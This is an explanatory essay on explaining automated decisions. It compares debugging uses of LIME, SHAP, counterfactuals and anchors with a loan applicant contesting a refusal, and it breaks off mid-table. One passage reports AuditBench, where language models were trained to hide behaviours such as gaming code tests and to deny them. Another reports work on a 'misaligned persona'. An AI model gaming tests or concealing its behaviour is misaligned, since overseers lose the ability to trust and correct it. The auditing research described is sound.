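# Explaining automated decisions: debugging a model versus contesting a decision

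## Automated decisions and how they are explained

An automated decision is one that software makes about a person, or prepares for an employee to make, using data about that person. Banks use such software to grant or refuse loans, employers to choose whom to interview, and public bodies to award benefits. Much of it relies on machine learning, in which a computer derives a decision rule from records of past cases, and that rule can be too complicated for anyone to understand. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that develops methods for making these systems understandable. Engineers use these methods to find faults in a model, but lawmakers, courts and much of the public also expect them to help people challenge a decision.

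A bank refuses a woman a loan after its software scores her application, and four people want an explanation. The applicant wants the bank to reverse the refusal if it was a mistake. Otherwise, she wants to know what to change before she applies again, which the literature calls recourse. The bank's engineer wants to know whether the model works as intended, and will fix it if it does not. A judge hearing the applicant's complaint has to determine whether the bank had lawful grounds for refusing her. A researcher who studies why people default on loans treats her case as one data point among thousands, and wants an explanation because a model that predicts default well may have picked up a pattern worth knowing about.

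Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell noticed early, in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), that machine learning researchers and scholars of law and ethics meant different things by "explanation". The machine learning researchers had mostly wanted help with debugging, or approximations that showed a programmer which features mattered. The legal and ethical scholars wanted to understand the logic of a decision so that they could assess whether it was lawful, contest it and settle who was liable.

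The applicant is the *decision subject*, the person the bank is making a decision about. The bank is the *deployer*, which uses the model to decide and usually also supplies the explanation. The recipient of an explanation may be the decision subject or an outside examiner, such as a court or regulator. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations and found that executives, engineers, regulators and domain experts such as loan officers wanted explanations, as did the people affected by the model's output.

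### From features to a decision

A bank would like to lend only to people who will repay. It cannot know who will when they apply, so it predicts this from *features*, measured facts about a person that tend to go with repayment, such as income, existing debt and payment history. Some lenders use a wider range of features. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2026) cites research on online lenders in which digital traces, such as an applicant's operating system and email provider, separated good borrowers from bad ones at least as well as a credit bureau's score.

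To build the model, engineers take past loans whose outcome they know and run a training algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, until the predictions fit those outcomes closely. The finished model is a function $f$ that takes a person's features $x$ and returns a score $f(x)$. The score may be an estimated probability of repayment or simply a number of points. A threshold $t$ then turns the score into a decision $h(x)$:

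$$h(x) = \begin{cases} \text{approve} & \text{if } f(x) \ge t \\ \text{reject} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The bank has to choose the threshold, and any choice will lead to some errors. If the threshold is high, the bank rejects some people who would have repaid, and if it is low, the bank lends to some who will default. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, therefore treat the choice as an ethical one. They also distinguish a person's true features, $x$, from the values the decision maker has on file, $\tilde{x}$, which are the only values the model receives.

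Suppose the bank in this case uses the following model, with money in thousands of euros, and approves any score of 20 or more:

$$f(x) = \text{income} - 2 \times \text{debt} - 10 \times \text{missed payments}$$

The applicant's file shows an income of 40, a debt of 10 and one missed payment. Her score is 40 − 20 − 10 = 10, and the bank rejects her.

### Interpretable models, post hoc explanations and the setting

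This model has only three features and three weights, so anyone can see how it works. Specialists call such a model *inherently interpretable*. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, gives logistic regression, a standard statistical formula for estimating probabilities, as a typical example because the whole calculation is visible, though reading it takes some expertise. According to Evite and colleagues, regulated lenders still commonly use linear scorecards like this one because auditors can check them easily, though the scorecards may predict less well on complex data.

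Models quickly lose this openness as they grow. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network on three inputs (a law student's race, earlier grades and entrance exam score), and it had 941 weights. Nobody can follow a decision through that many numbers, let alone through the millions in a large network. For such "black boxes", engineers use *post hoc* explanation, in which they leave the model unchanged and compute an account of its output afterwards.

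The use of post hoc explanation is disputed. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that it is likely to perpetuate bad practice, and that designers should build interpretable models from the start when the stakes are high. Explanation methods are nonetheless widely used. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of firms were already using AI. According to *The Bank of England and the FCA's survey on AI*, a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, 81% of those firms used some explainability method, most often feature importance and Shapley values.

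An explanation can also be *local* or *global*. A local explanation covers one output for one input, such as this applicant's score of 10. A global explanation covers the whole model, including, for example, the weight it gives to income across all applicants. For a formula as simple as the bank's, the global explanation is the formula itself, and the local one follows from it by arithmetic. A large model may have no short global explanation. This helps explain why none of the people Bhatt and colleagues interviewed reported deploying a global method, although some were studying them.

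The relation between the people involved matters as much as the form of the explanation. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) calls a setting *cooperative* when those who build the system, those who explain it and those who use the explanation have the same goal. Its main examples are debugging and scientific research. Another is a company that develops a skin cancer detector together with the doctors who will use it. A setting is *adversarial* when the giver and the receiver of the explanation have opposed interests, as when a bank must explain a refusal to a customer who may use the explanation against it. In the loan case, the engineer and the researcher work in cooperative settings, but the applicant does not. The judge does not either, because he or she depends on a party to the dispute for information.

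### LIME: a straight line near one case

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that the method needs only the model's outputs and works whatever the model's internal structure. A complicated function may look nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fit a simple linear model to the complicated one near the case they want to explain.

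The computation has four steps. LIME generates several thousand altered versions $z$ of the applicant's data. It runs the model on each of them and records the output $f(z)$. It gives each altered version a weight $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-d(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $d$ is a measure of distance and $\sigma$ sets the size of the neighbourhood, so that versions close to the real applicant count for more. Finally it looks for the linear function $g$ that best reproduces the recorded outputs:

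$$\arg\min_{g} \; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity. In the original paper, it caps the number of features $g$ may use so that a person can understand the result. For texts and images, $g$ works on a simplified version of the input, such as a list of the words present. The explanation consists of the coefficients of $g$, one for each feature it retains. Ribeiro and colleagues report that a laptop took less than three seconds to produce an explanation for a model of 1,000 decision trees, using 5,000 samples.

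The fit on the loan model is perfect because $f$ is linear. Without a cap on features, a regression on income, debt and missed payments returns the bank's weights of 1, −2 and −10. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) proves a similar result for the default version of LIME for tabular data. On a linear model, given enough samples, LIME's numbers are proportional to the model's coefficients, and features the model does not use receive zero. The paper also proves that LIME produces potentially misleading artefacts on models that divide the data into separate regions and give each region its own output.

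LIME's results depend on which output the engineer explains and on the size of the neighbourhood. Suppose the engineer applies LIME to the decision, coded as 0 or 1, instead of the score, and sets $\sigma$ very small. The applicant is 10 points short of the threshold, so practically every sample with any weight is another rejection. The best line through identical outputs is flat, so all three coefficients come out close to zero. If a model bends sharply even close to the case in question, no linear function will fit it well. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the misfit on the samples and showing it to the user.

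### SHAP: sharing out a difference

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides the difference between an applicant's score and the average score among the model's features. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases the method on Shapley values, which are used in cooperative game theory to divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. SHAP treats the features as the players and the difference in scores as the payoff.

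The method imagines learning the applicant's features one at a time. Let $v(S)$ be the score one would expect on average for somebody about whom one knows only the features in the set $S$. With nothing known, $v$ is the average score; with everything known, it is the applicant's actual score. The contribution of feature $i$ is the change in $v$ when one learns it. Since that change may depend on what one already knew, SHAP averages it over every possible order. For $M$ features this gives

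$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \,\not\ni\, i} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

where the sum runs over all sets of features that leave out $i$, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

Suppose the bank compares the applicant with average applicants, who have an income of 50, a debt of 10, no missed payments, and therefore a score of 30. Learning that her income is 40 lowers the expected score from 30 to 20. Her debt of 10 is average, so the expected score stays at 20. Her missed payment lowers it to 10. The attributions are therefore −10 for income, 0 for debt and −10 for the missed payment. In a linear model with independent features, the order in which the features are considered does not matter, and each attribution is the feature's weight times its difference from the average.

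The averaging matters when features interact. Suppose a different model deducts 20 points only from people who have both a low income and a missed payment, and we compare such a person with someone who has neither. If the low income is considered first, the expected score doesn't change, and the whole 20-point loss is attributed to the missed payment. If the missed payment is considered first, the loss is attributed to the low income. SHAP averages the two results and assigns −10 to each feature. This is a sensible convention, but the even split doesn't correspond to anything inside the model.

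Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. The attributions plus the average score must equal the actual score (30 − 10 + 0 − 10 = 10 in the loan case). A feature that is missing from the input must receive zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its attribution must not fall. This uniqueness is a large part of the method's appeal, but it holds only for a fixed way of computing $v(S)$. The average is taken over a set of cases called the *reference data*, and choosing different cases changes the attributions even when the model stays the same. Software also commonly treats features as independent of one another when it estimates $v(S)$, which is a doubtful assumption for income and debt.

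Computing Shapley values exactly is also slow, because the number of sets of features doubles with each added feature and passes a billion at thirty. Lundberg and Lee therefore proposed approximations. The best known, Kernel SHAP, keeps LIME's linear fit but replaces its weights and penalty with ones that make the fitted coefficients equal the Shapley values.

### Counterfactual explanations: the nearest case with another outcome

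A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision. In the example Wachter and colleagues give, which is also about a loan, the bank refused an applicant who earned £30,000 but would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned £45,000. Such an explanation does not describe how the model works internally, and the recipient does not need to know.

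To find a counterfactual, one holds the model fixed and searches for an altered input $x'$ that reaches a target score $y'$ and lies as close as possible to the real input:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

The squared term grows as the score for the altered input moves further from the target $y'$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that term. In practice the program solves for $x'$, raises $\lambda$ and solves again until the score is close enough to $y'$. Wachter and colleagues start the search from several random points, partly to avoid getting stuck on a poor solution. The searches end at different points, which gives several counterfactuals for the same person.

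Everything then turns on what "close" means. Their suggestion is to add up the changes in all the features, after dividing each change by that feature's usual spread in the population:

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

$\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of feature $k$, the typical distance of a person's value from the median. A feature that varies a lot between people can therefore change a lot while adding little to the total distance. With plain squared distance on the law school data, and race limited to its two coded values, the search produced earlier grade averages of 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another, while the real students' averages ranged from 2.4 to 3.7. With the distance above, the search kept those grades unchanged and changed exam scores, along with race in two of the five cases.

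In the loan case, three single changes would each bring the score to 20, enough for approval: an income of 50, a debt of 5, or no missed payment. Suppose the median absolute deviation is 20 for income and 5 for debt. Raising income by 10 is then a distance of 10/20 = 0.5, and cutting debt by 5 is a distance of 5/5 = 1, so the income change is closer. Combining an income of 45 with a debt of 7.5 also brings the score to 20, but at a distance of 0.75. This distance favours changes to one or a few features, which suits an explanation that people have to read. If incomes varied less, with a deviation of 8, the income change would have a distance of 1.25 and the debt change would be closer, even though the woman and the model are the same. For missed payments, the median absolute deviation is zero if more than half of all applicants have none. The formula then divides by zero, and the bank's engineer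 has to pick another scale.

### Anchors: a rule that is enough

LIME coefficients don't show how far from the explained case they still apply. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) noticed that users may apply such an explanation to cases where it fails, and proposed if-then rules that specify which cases they cover. An *anchor* is a set of conditions, all true of the explained case, under which the model almost always gives the same output, whatever the other features are.

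Two quantities define the method. Let $A$ be a rule and $\mathcal{D}$ a distribution of altered or comparable cases. *Precision* is the share of cases under the rule that receive the same decision as the applicant, and *coverage* is the share of all cases to which the rule applies:

$$\mathrm{prec}(A) = P_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\cdot \mid A)}\bigl(h(z) = h(x)\bigr), \qquad \mathrm{cov}(A) = P_{z \sim \mathcal{D}}\bigl(A(z) = 1\bigr)$$

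The method searches for the rule with the greatest coverage among those whose precision reaches a chosen level $\tau$, 0.95 in the paper. It estimates precision from samples, so the rule must satisfy $\mathrm{prec}(A) \ge \tau$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, for some small $\delta$. There are too many possible rules to try them all, so the simplest version of the search starts with an empty rule, repeatedly adds the condition that raises the estimated precision most, and stops when the rule meets this requirement. For a model of loans on the Lending Club website, one anchor was a FICO score (a common US credit score) of 649 or less, which was enough for the prediction "bad loan".

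For the rejected applicant, one candidate rule is "income at most 40 and debt at least 10". The highest possible score under this rule is 20, which requires an income of exactly 40, a debt of exactly 10 and a clean payment record. The bank rejects everyone else the rule covers, so its precision is close to 1. Another candidate is "income at most 40 and at least one missed payment". This rule wrongly predicts rejection for some people with debts of 5 or less, and it covers fewer people where missed payments are rare. The search could well return the first rule, which leaves out the missed payment.

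### One applicant, several true answers

The table sets out the numbers for the loan case.

| Feature | On the applicant's file | Average applicant | LIME coefficient | SHAP attribution | Value that alone would bring approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 50 | 1 | −10 | 50 |
| Debt | 10 | 10 | −2 | 0 | 5 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0 | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Score | 10 | 30 | | | 20 |

SHAP and LIME can treat the same feature differently. SHAP gives the applicant's debt an attribution of zero, while LIME's coefficient shows that each further thousand euros of debt lowers her score by two points. As Bordt and colleagues explain, LIME follows the slope of the function at the applicant's position, while SHAP compares her with a reference population. Her debt happens to match that population's average, so its attribution is zero. Paying off half of the debt would still have got her the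 loan, although she might conclude from the SHAP value that it had nothing to do with the refusal.

Now suppose the missed payment is not hers. Another woman has the same name, and the credit bureau that supplies the bank has put that woman's late payment in the applicant's file. Such errors happen. The National Consumer Law Center, a US advocacy organisation, listed "mixed files", in which a bureau combines two people's credit histories, first among the accuracy problems it described to a committee of the House of Representatives (NCLC 2021). Freiesleben and colleagues also give public records about someone with the same name as an example of how wrong values enter a lending decision.

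With the correct record, the applicant would have scored 40 − 20 = 20, and the bank would have approved her. All the explanations are still true of the model. The model deducts ten points for a missed payment, her score on file is 20 below the average, and each of the three changes would have reversed the decision. The rule about income and debt is still right for nearly everyone it covers, though not for her once her record is corrected. But none of the explanations shows whether the record is right, because each is computed from the values on file.

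The counterfactual about the missed payment would at least show her which entry to check. Wachter and colleagues described counterfactuals as a way for people to audit their own data for mistakes. She would still need evidence from outside the model to establish that the late payment was somebody else's. If the bank had sent her only the counterfactual about income, which is just as true, she would have had no reason to look at her payment history.

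## Explanations for debugging a model

Debugging a model means finding and repairing faults in the model, its data or the surrounding code. The bank's engineer has access to all three and the authority to change them. He can compute explanations for thousands of decisions, alter any input and run the model again, or retrain it. An explanation succeeds for him if it helps him find a fault. It can be crude, because he will check it before acting on it, and nobody he works with gains from misleading him.

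Suppose the engineer computes SHAP attributions for every rejection. In a normal month, missed payments lower the score of about 200 in every 1,000 rejected applicants. This month the figure is 350. He looks up the late payments behind these attributions and finds that many belong to accounts at addresses where the applicant has never lived. The credit bureau has started matching late payments to people by name and year of birth alone. After the bureau corrects its files, he reruns the month's applications. The woman whose file contained her namesake's late payment now scores 20 instead of 10, and the bank can approve her loan.

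The engineer did not need exact attributions, because the jump from 200 to 350 would still have stood out if each had been wrong by a third. If the jump had instead come from a recession making more people pay late, the engineer would have wasted an afternoon. No single explanation could have revealed the error, since the applicant's attribution of −10 would have been the same for somebody who really had missed a payment. The engineer found the error by comparing a thousand cases and then checking addresses, which are not among the model's features.

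### Who uses explanations

Bhatt and colleagues interviewed practitioners for a 2020 study and found that machine learning engineers were the most common users of explanations, mostly to check models before deployment. About twenty of the interviewees were data scientists who had no explanation tools yet. They wanted to know why a model did badly on certain inputs, which features they could drop, and whether changes in the incoming data affected the features that mattered most.

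The organisations that already used explanations had found some faults with them. One company made software that reads drivers' facial expressions. Its detector for raised cheeks turned out to rely on the mouth, because people usually raise their cheeks when they smile. Engineers saw this on heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that most affect the output. But they could not inspect 100 million video frames one by one, and averaging the maps produced nothing meaningful. An insurer tried to identify the past drivers who had most influenced each customer's risk score, but kept getting the same few outliers whoever the customer was.

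Few of these explanations reached the people affected by the decisions, partly because they often conflicted with what domain experts believed. Some of these conflicts arose because the models had learned coincidental patterns. An engineer wants to know about such a conflict, but a company has good reason not to send a customer an explanation that reveals one.

More recent interviews suggest that many engineers do without these tools. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with fifteen engineers, data scientists and product staff at nine news organisations, including the BBC and Der Spiegel. Explainability was rarely a priority, even at organisations with a personalised recommender system, because daily operations came first. Some teams had built visual tools that helped engineers discuss recommendations with the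 newsroom. Practice differs between industries, since most of the AI-using firms in the Bank of England's survey had some explainability method.

Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position*, argue that research on explanation has suffered from mixing two purposes, which they label RED and BLUE. RED explanations are for developers and researchers, who use them for research, exploration and debugging. These readers can cope with complexity and need an explanation that is faithful to the model. BLUE explanations serve responsible use, legal requirements, trust and ethics, and need to be simple because their readers are customers or patients. The labels also refer to computer security, where a red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses and a blue team defends it. Biecek and Samek find that recent surveys of the field mostly discuss BLUE goals, and they want more work on RED ones.

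This division changes what counts as a bad explanation. Researchers sometimes test a method for medical images by comparing its heat map with a doctor's outline of the tumour. If the two differ, the method may be poor, but the model may also be looking in the wrong place, which is what a developer hopes to discover. Biecek and Samek also object when reviewers demand that every new method be tested on ordinary users. A tool for developers does not need to make sense to patients, but their own criterion, that a good method brings a measurable benefit, calls for evidence that it works for developers.

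### Faults planted on purpose

Researchers test whether explanations help people find faults in a model by planting faults and checking whether people find them. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) sorts faults by where they enter. The training data may contain wrong labels or *spurious signals*, patterns that predict the label but have no meaningful connection to the task. The model may have faulty weights, for instance because a coding error has reset some of them. Or the model may receive inputs unlike anything in its training data.

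To create a spurious signal, researchers pasted every bird in a set of photographs onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. The network learned the backgrounds so well that it classified 97% of empty skies and forests as the animal paired with them. Heat maps drawn with fifteen attribution methods, including LIME and SHAP, correctly put weight on the background.

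Other faults were hard to see in the heat maps. The researchers trained a model after flipping the labels of 10% of the training images, then compared its heat maps for these images with those from a model trained on the correct labels. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, so an engineer would have had little chance of spotting the wrong labels. One family of methods produced much the same maps even after the researchers reset the weights in the network's upper layers.

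Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers, and to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. The median ratings with the three kinds of heat map were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model and 2, 2 and 3 for the one that relied on backgrounds. Most participants noticed that the maps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, yet some recommended the model anyway. They rejected the model trained on wrong labels more firmly, but mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

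### Signals that nobody suspects

A background of bamboo is easy to notice. A second study, *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), considers an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image. The paper cites a real case of such a fault, in which a model for detecting hip fractures relied on the type of scanner.

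The researchers used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted one of three signals in a single class of images: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. For example, they put the tag on the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty, in a model that estimates bone age. To confirm that a model had learned the signal, they took images without it that the model assigned to other classes, added the signal and counted how many moved to the tagged class. If $x$ is the original image, $x^{+}$ the same image with the signal and $j$ the class in question, this gives

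$$\text{spurious score} = P\bigl(h(x^{+}) = j \mid h(x) \neq j\bigr)$$

They called a model spurious if the score was above 0.85, and normal if it was below 0.1 for every class and signal.

Having models of both kinds made it possible to measure how useful a heat map would be to somebody who suspects the signal and to somebody who doesn't. Each of the three measures scores the visual similarity between two maps. Scores of 0.2 to 0.4 counted as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

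| Measure | Maps compared | Meaning of a high value | Result for bone age with the tag (four methods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Spurious model on tagged images, against a map of the tag alone | The method confirms a tag that the engineer suspects | 0.65 to 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | Spurious and normal model, both on untagged images | The engineer sees nothing unusual in the spurious model | 0.35 to 0.75 |
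| False alarm | Normal and spurious model, both on tagged images | The normal model appears to rely on the tag too | 0.51 to 0.68 |

The first row is encouraging for an engineer who already suspects the tag, but the last row shows that the maps also highlighted the tag when the model ignored it. A bright patch over the tag is therefore a reason to test the model, not proof that the tag affects the output.

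The middle row is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from it that the maps don't reveal an unknown signal. But three of the four methods scored below 0.4, which on their own scale means the two models' maps looked rather different. The better argument for their conclusion is that a real engineer has no normal model to compare with, and a map of an untagged image can't highlight a tag.

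The same difficulty affects the other two kinds of explanation the researchers tested. TCAV measures how strongly a model's output depends on a concept, such as "hospital tag", which the user has to define with example images, so it cannot find a concept the user never thought of. Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on a prediction, and they bring up the tagged ones only if the engineer starts from a tagged image. Heat maps and TCAV both did poorly with blur, even when the researchers suspected it and tested for it directly.

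The study's 200 participants rated models for classifying dog breeds, again from 1 to 5. About half of them had trained a model before. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. These are the median ratings:

| Participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
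|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, all three kinds of explanation raised some doubt about the spurious model, lowering its rating from 4 to 3. Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected it. The warning backfired for people who saw only predictions, lowering their rating of the normal model from 4 to 3 and leaving the spurious model at 4.

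These results are from image classifiers of several years ago. Researchers have since found at least one way to look for signals that nobody suspects, which is to search the training data. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does this for Tulu 3, an openly available language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text). It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down the numbers inside a model, its *activations*, into features that people can often name. The researchers used these features to search for spurious correlations and found that mathematics questions in a particular format made the model add "I hope it is correct" to its answer.

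### Do newer tools find more?

Large language models have changed debugging because their faults are often behaviours, such as flattering the user, and engineers may have no single wrong output to start from. In 2026, two research groups tested whether tools that read a model's activations help to find such faults, and both used AI agents as the investigators.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, set a task that resembles a credit decision. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a certain car, about cases described by ten fields. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the fields. An agent saw ten cases with the model's answers, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's answers to further cases.

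When the models gave no reasons for their answers, the agent predicted 75.0% of them correctly without any tool. The best tool, a form of feature attribution called relevance patching, raised this to 79.7%, and a simpler gradient-based attribution method raised it to 77.9%. Sparse autoencoders and the other tools for reading activations gave no reliable improvement. Zhong and colleagues found that this was because the scores from most of these tools depended largely on which field the agent was looking at, and little on whether the rule used that field. Attribution did separate the relevant fields from the rest. But identifying the fields is only part of working out the rule, and for rules with four fields every method dropped to between 57% and 61%, not far above guessing.

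This study is informative because it includes a comparison with an agent that had no tools. An investigator can learn a lot by asking a model questions, so a tool deserves credit only for what it adds. Some of the models had learned to state their true rule when asked, and asking them worked at least as well as any tool. An engineer cannot count on a model to do this, since its stated reasons may be false.

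*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses planted faults that are harder to describe. It contains 56 versions of a larger language model, each trained to have one of fourteen hidden behaviours and to deny it when asked. One behaviour was writing code that passes a set of tests without solving the problem, and another was a slight preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An agent investigated each model and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

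The agent identified 35.5% of the behaviours by chatting with the models. A tool that has a second model write many varied prompts gave the biggest improvement, to 58.0%. Tools that read or alter activations raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to investigate, but made the agent slightly worse on the models with the strongest training against confessing.

Part of the problem was that the agent made poor use of the evidence. For the model that cheated on code tests, a sparse autoencoder found features about the format of programming contests. That was a good clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never guessed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. The gap may be smaller for an experienced engineer, or for a more capable agent than the fairly small model they used. They expect it to narrow as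 agents improve.

Predicting a model's answers or guessing its hidden behaviour is still not the same as repairing it. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose to measure the repair directly. Their benchmark is for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards. They break such a program on purpose, for instance by making a temperature sensor in a simulated data centre read five degrees too high. An AI coding agent then tries to fix it with the help of one explanation method, which it may use repeatedly to test one idea after another. If $P$ is the program's performance, the score is

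$$\text{repair score} = \frac{P_{\text{repaired}} - P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{broken}}}$$

limited to values between 0 and 1. Each method's result is its lead over an agent that had no explanation method. For an upper comparison, another agent receives a plain description of the fault.

This study has been designed but has no results yet. Rachum and colleagues predict that, for some fault, at least one method will leave the agent worse off than no explanation at all, because it reports a real symptom unrelated to the cause. Earlier evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. They cite a 2021 experiment by Olson and colleagues in which counterfactual explanations raised the share of non-experts who found the flaw in a game-playing program from 57% to 90%. They also cite ALMANACS, a 2023 benchmark for language models in which no explanation method did better than giving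 no explanation.

### Hypothesis, access and intervention

An engineer who notices a suspicious pattern still has to show that it causes the fault. This requires a hypothesis about the cause, access to the model and its data, and an intervention (a change that should make the fault disappear if the hypothesis is right). In the loan example, the engineer corrected the bureau's records and ran the model again.

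*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes networks trained to judge whether a person in a real photograph is smiling. Stefanowski's group found that the networks tended to classify people wearing neckties as not smiling. Neckties correlated with gender in the data, so a network could treat men and women differently without any information about gender. Heat maps highlighted the tie, and a related technique identified the neurons involved. The group then applied several methods that remove a concept from a trained network. After most of them, the maps no longer highlighted the tie and the chosen measures of fairness improved. The improvement in fairness is the more convincing result, because it does not depend on the explanation method being right.

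Some models are designed so that experts can easily correct their intermediate steps. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of concepts chosen by experts and then bases its output on them, so an expert who sees a wrong concept can correct it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) cites a 2020 study of knee X-rays in which such corrections improved the predictions significantly. The drawback is that experts usually have to draw up a new list of concepts for each task.

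For models without such a design, engineers can *steer* internal components, which means turning them up or down and watching the output. *From Attribution to Action* (Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) had eight machine learning researchers and engineers try this on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. A sparse autoencoder split CLIP's activations into components, and an attribution method ranked these by their effect on the prediction. Participants could at first only look at the ranking, but later got a slider for each component that could switch it off or double its strength.

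The first task involved images that CLIP misclassified because of words written on them. In the second, CLIP predicted a lower-status job when a woman replaced a man in the picture. All eight participants corrected both errors. Before they had the sliders, they could only guess from the ranking which component was responsible. One said you "can already guess" that the writing on the image was to blame. With the sliders, six of the eight based their trust on how the model responded to their changes. Most switched off a suspect component to see whether the right answer came back.

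The tasks were easy, though, because the participants knew the correct label and both faults were visible in the picture. One participant corrected the first error after four attempts without working out what was wrong, so correcting an output doesn't require a correct diagnosis. Three participants pointed out that fixing a single prediction is little evidence of how the model will handle other images, and three worried that changing one component might disrupt others. Similarly, if an engineer at the bank made the model ignore missed payments, the woman would get her loan, but so would applicants who really don't pay their debts.

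AI companies now debug their own language models in a similar way. Researchers at OpenAI studied why a model given extra training on insecure code also began to misbehave in unrelated conversations. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found a feature in GPT-4o that OpenAI calls a "misaligned persona". In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) write that the team first compared the model before and after the extra training and selected the features whose activity differed most. Further experiments showed which of these features controlled the misbehaviour. The team could do this because OpenAI had both versions of the model.

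Anthropic traced another fault to the training data. An early version of its model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages. In one case, a user wrote in English at three in the morning about feeling depressed, with a glass of vodka at hand, and the model replied in Russian. The researchers used a tool, explained in Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, that trains Claude to describe its own activations in words. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker.

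*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the case, reports that the descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" had appeared, and still did when the researchers replaced it with "champagne". This suggested that the obvious explanation, the word itself, was wrong, so the researchers searched the training data. They found examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. The technical paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability publication, reports that the team checked its case studies by independent means, including changing the prompt and inspecting the training data.

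The descriptions gave the researchers a hypothesis, but they needed the training data to confirm it. The work is much harder without that access. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports another experiment with the same tool, in which AI agents had to find out what was wrong with a deliberately flawed model without seeing its training data. They identified the cause in 12% of their attempts with the tool, and practically never with conversation or sparse autoencoders.

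## Explanations for discovering facts about the world

An engineer debugging a model knows roughly what it should do and looks for places where it does something else. Scientists use the same explanation tools to learn from a model. A researcher trains one on data about something she doesn't fully understand. If it predicts well, she examines which features it relies on, hoping to find a pattern nobody has noticed. She treats what she finds as a hypothesis about nature or society and tests it.

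*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes model audit, which is what the engineer does, from scientific inference, which is what the researcher does. An auditor distrusts the model and checks it against facts or norms he already has, while a researcher has to trust the model enough to learn from it. She should therefore audit it first, because if the model relies on a spurious signal, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray, she will learn only about the tag.

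### Three claims about one feature

Suppose a researcher studying loan defaults finds that her model relies heavily on the applicant's email provider, which some online lenders record. She might make any of three claims about this finding.

| Claim | In the loan research | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses the feature | Changing the email provider in the input changes the score | Access to the model, to alter the input and run it again |
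| The feature is associated with the outcome | Customers of one provider default more often than customers of another | Records of real borrowers whom the model has not seen |
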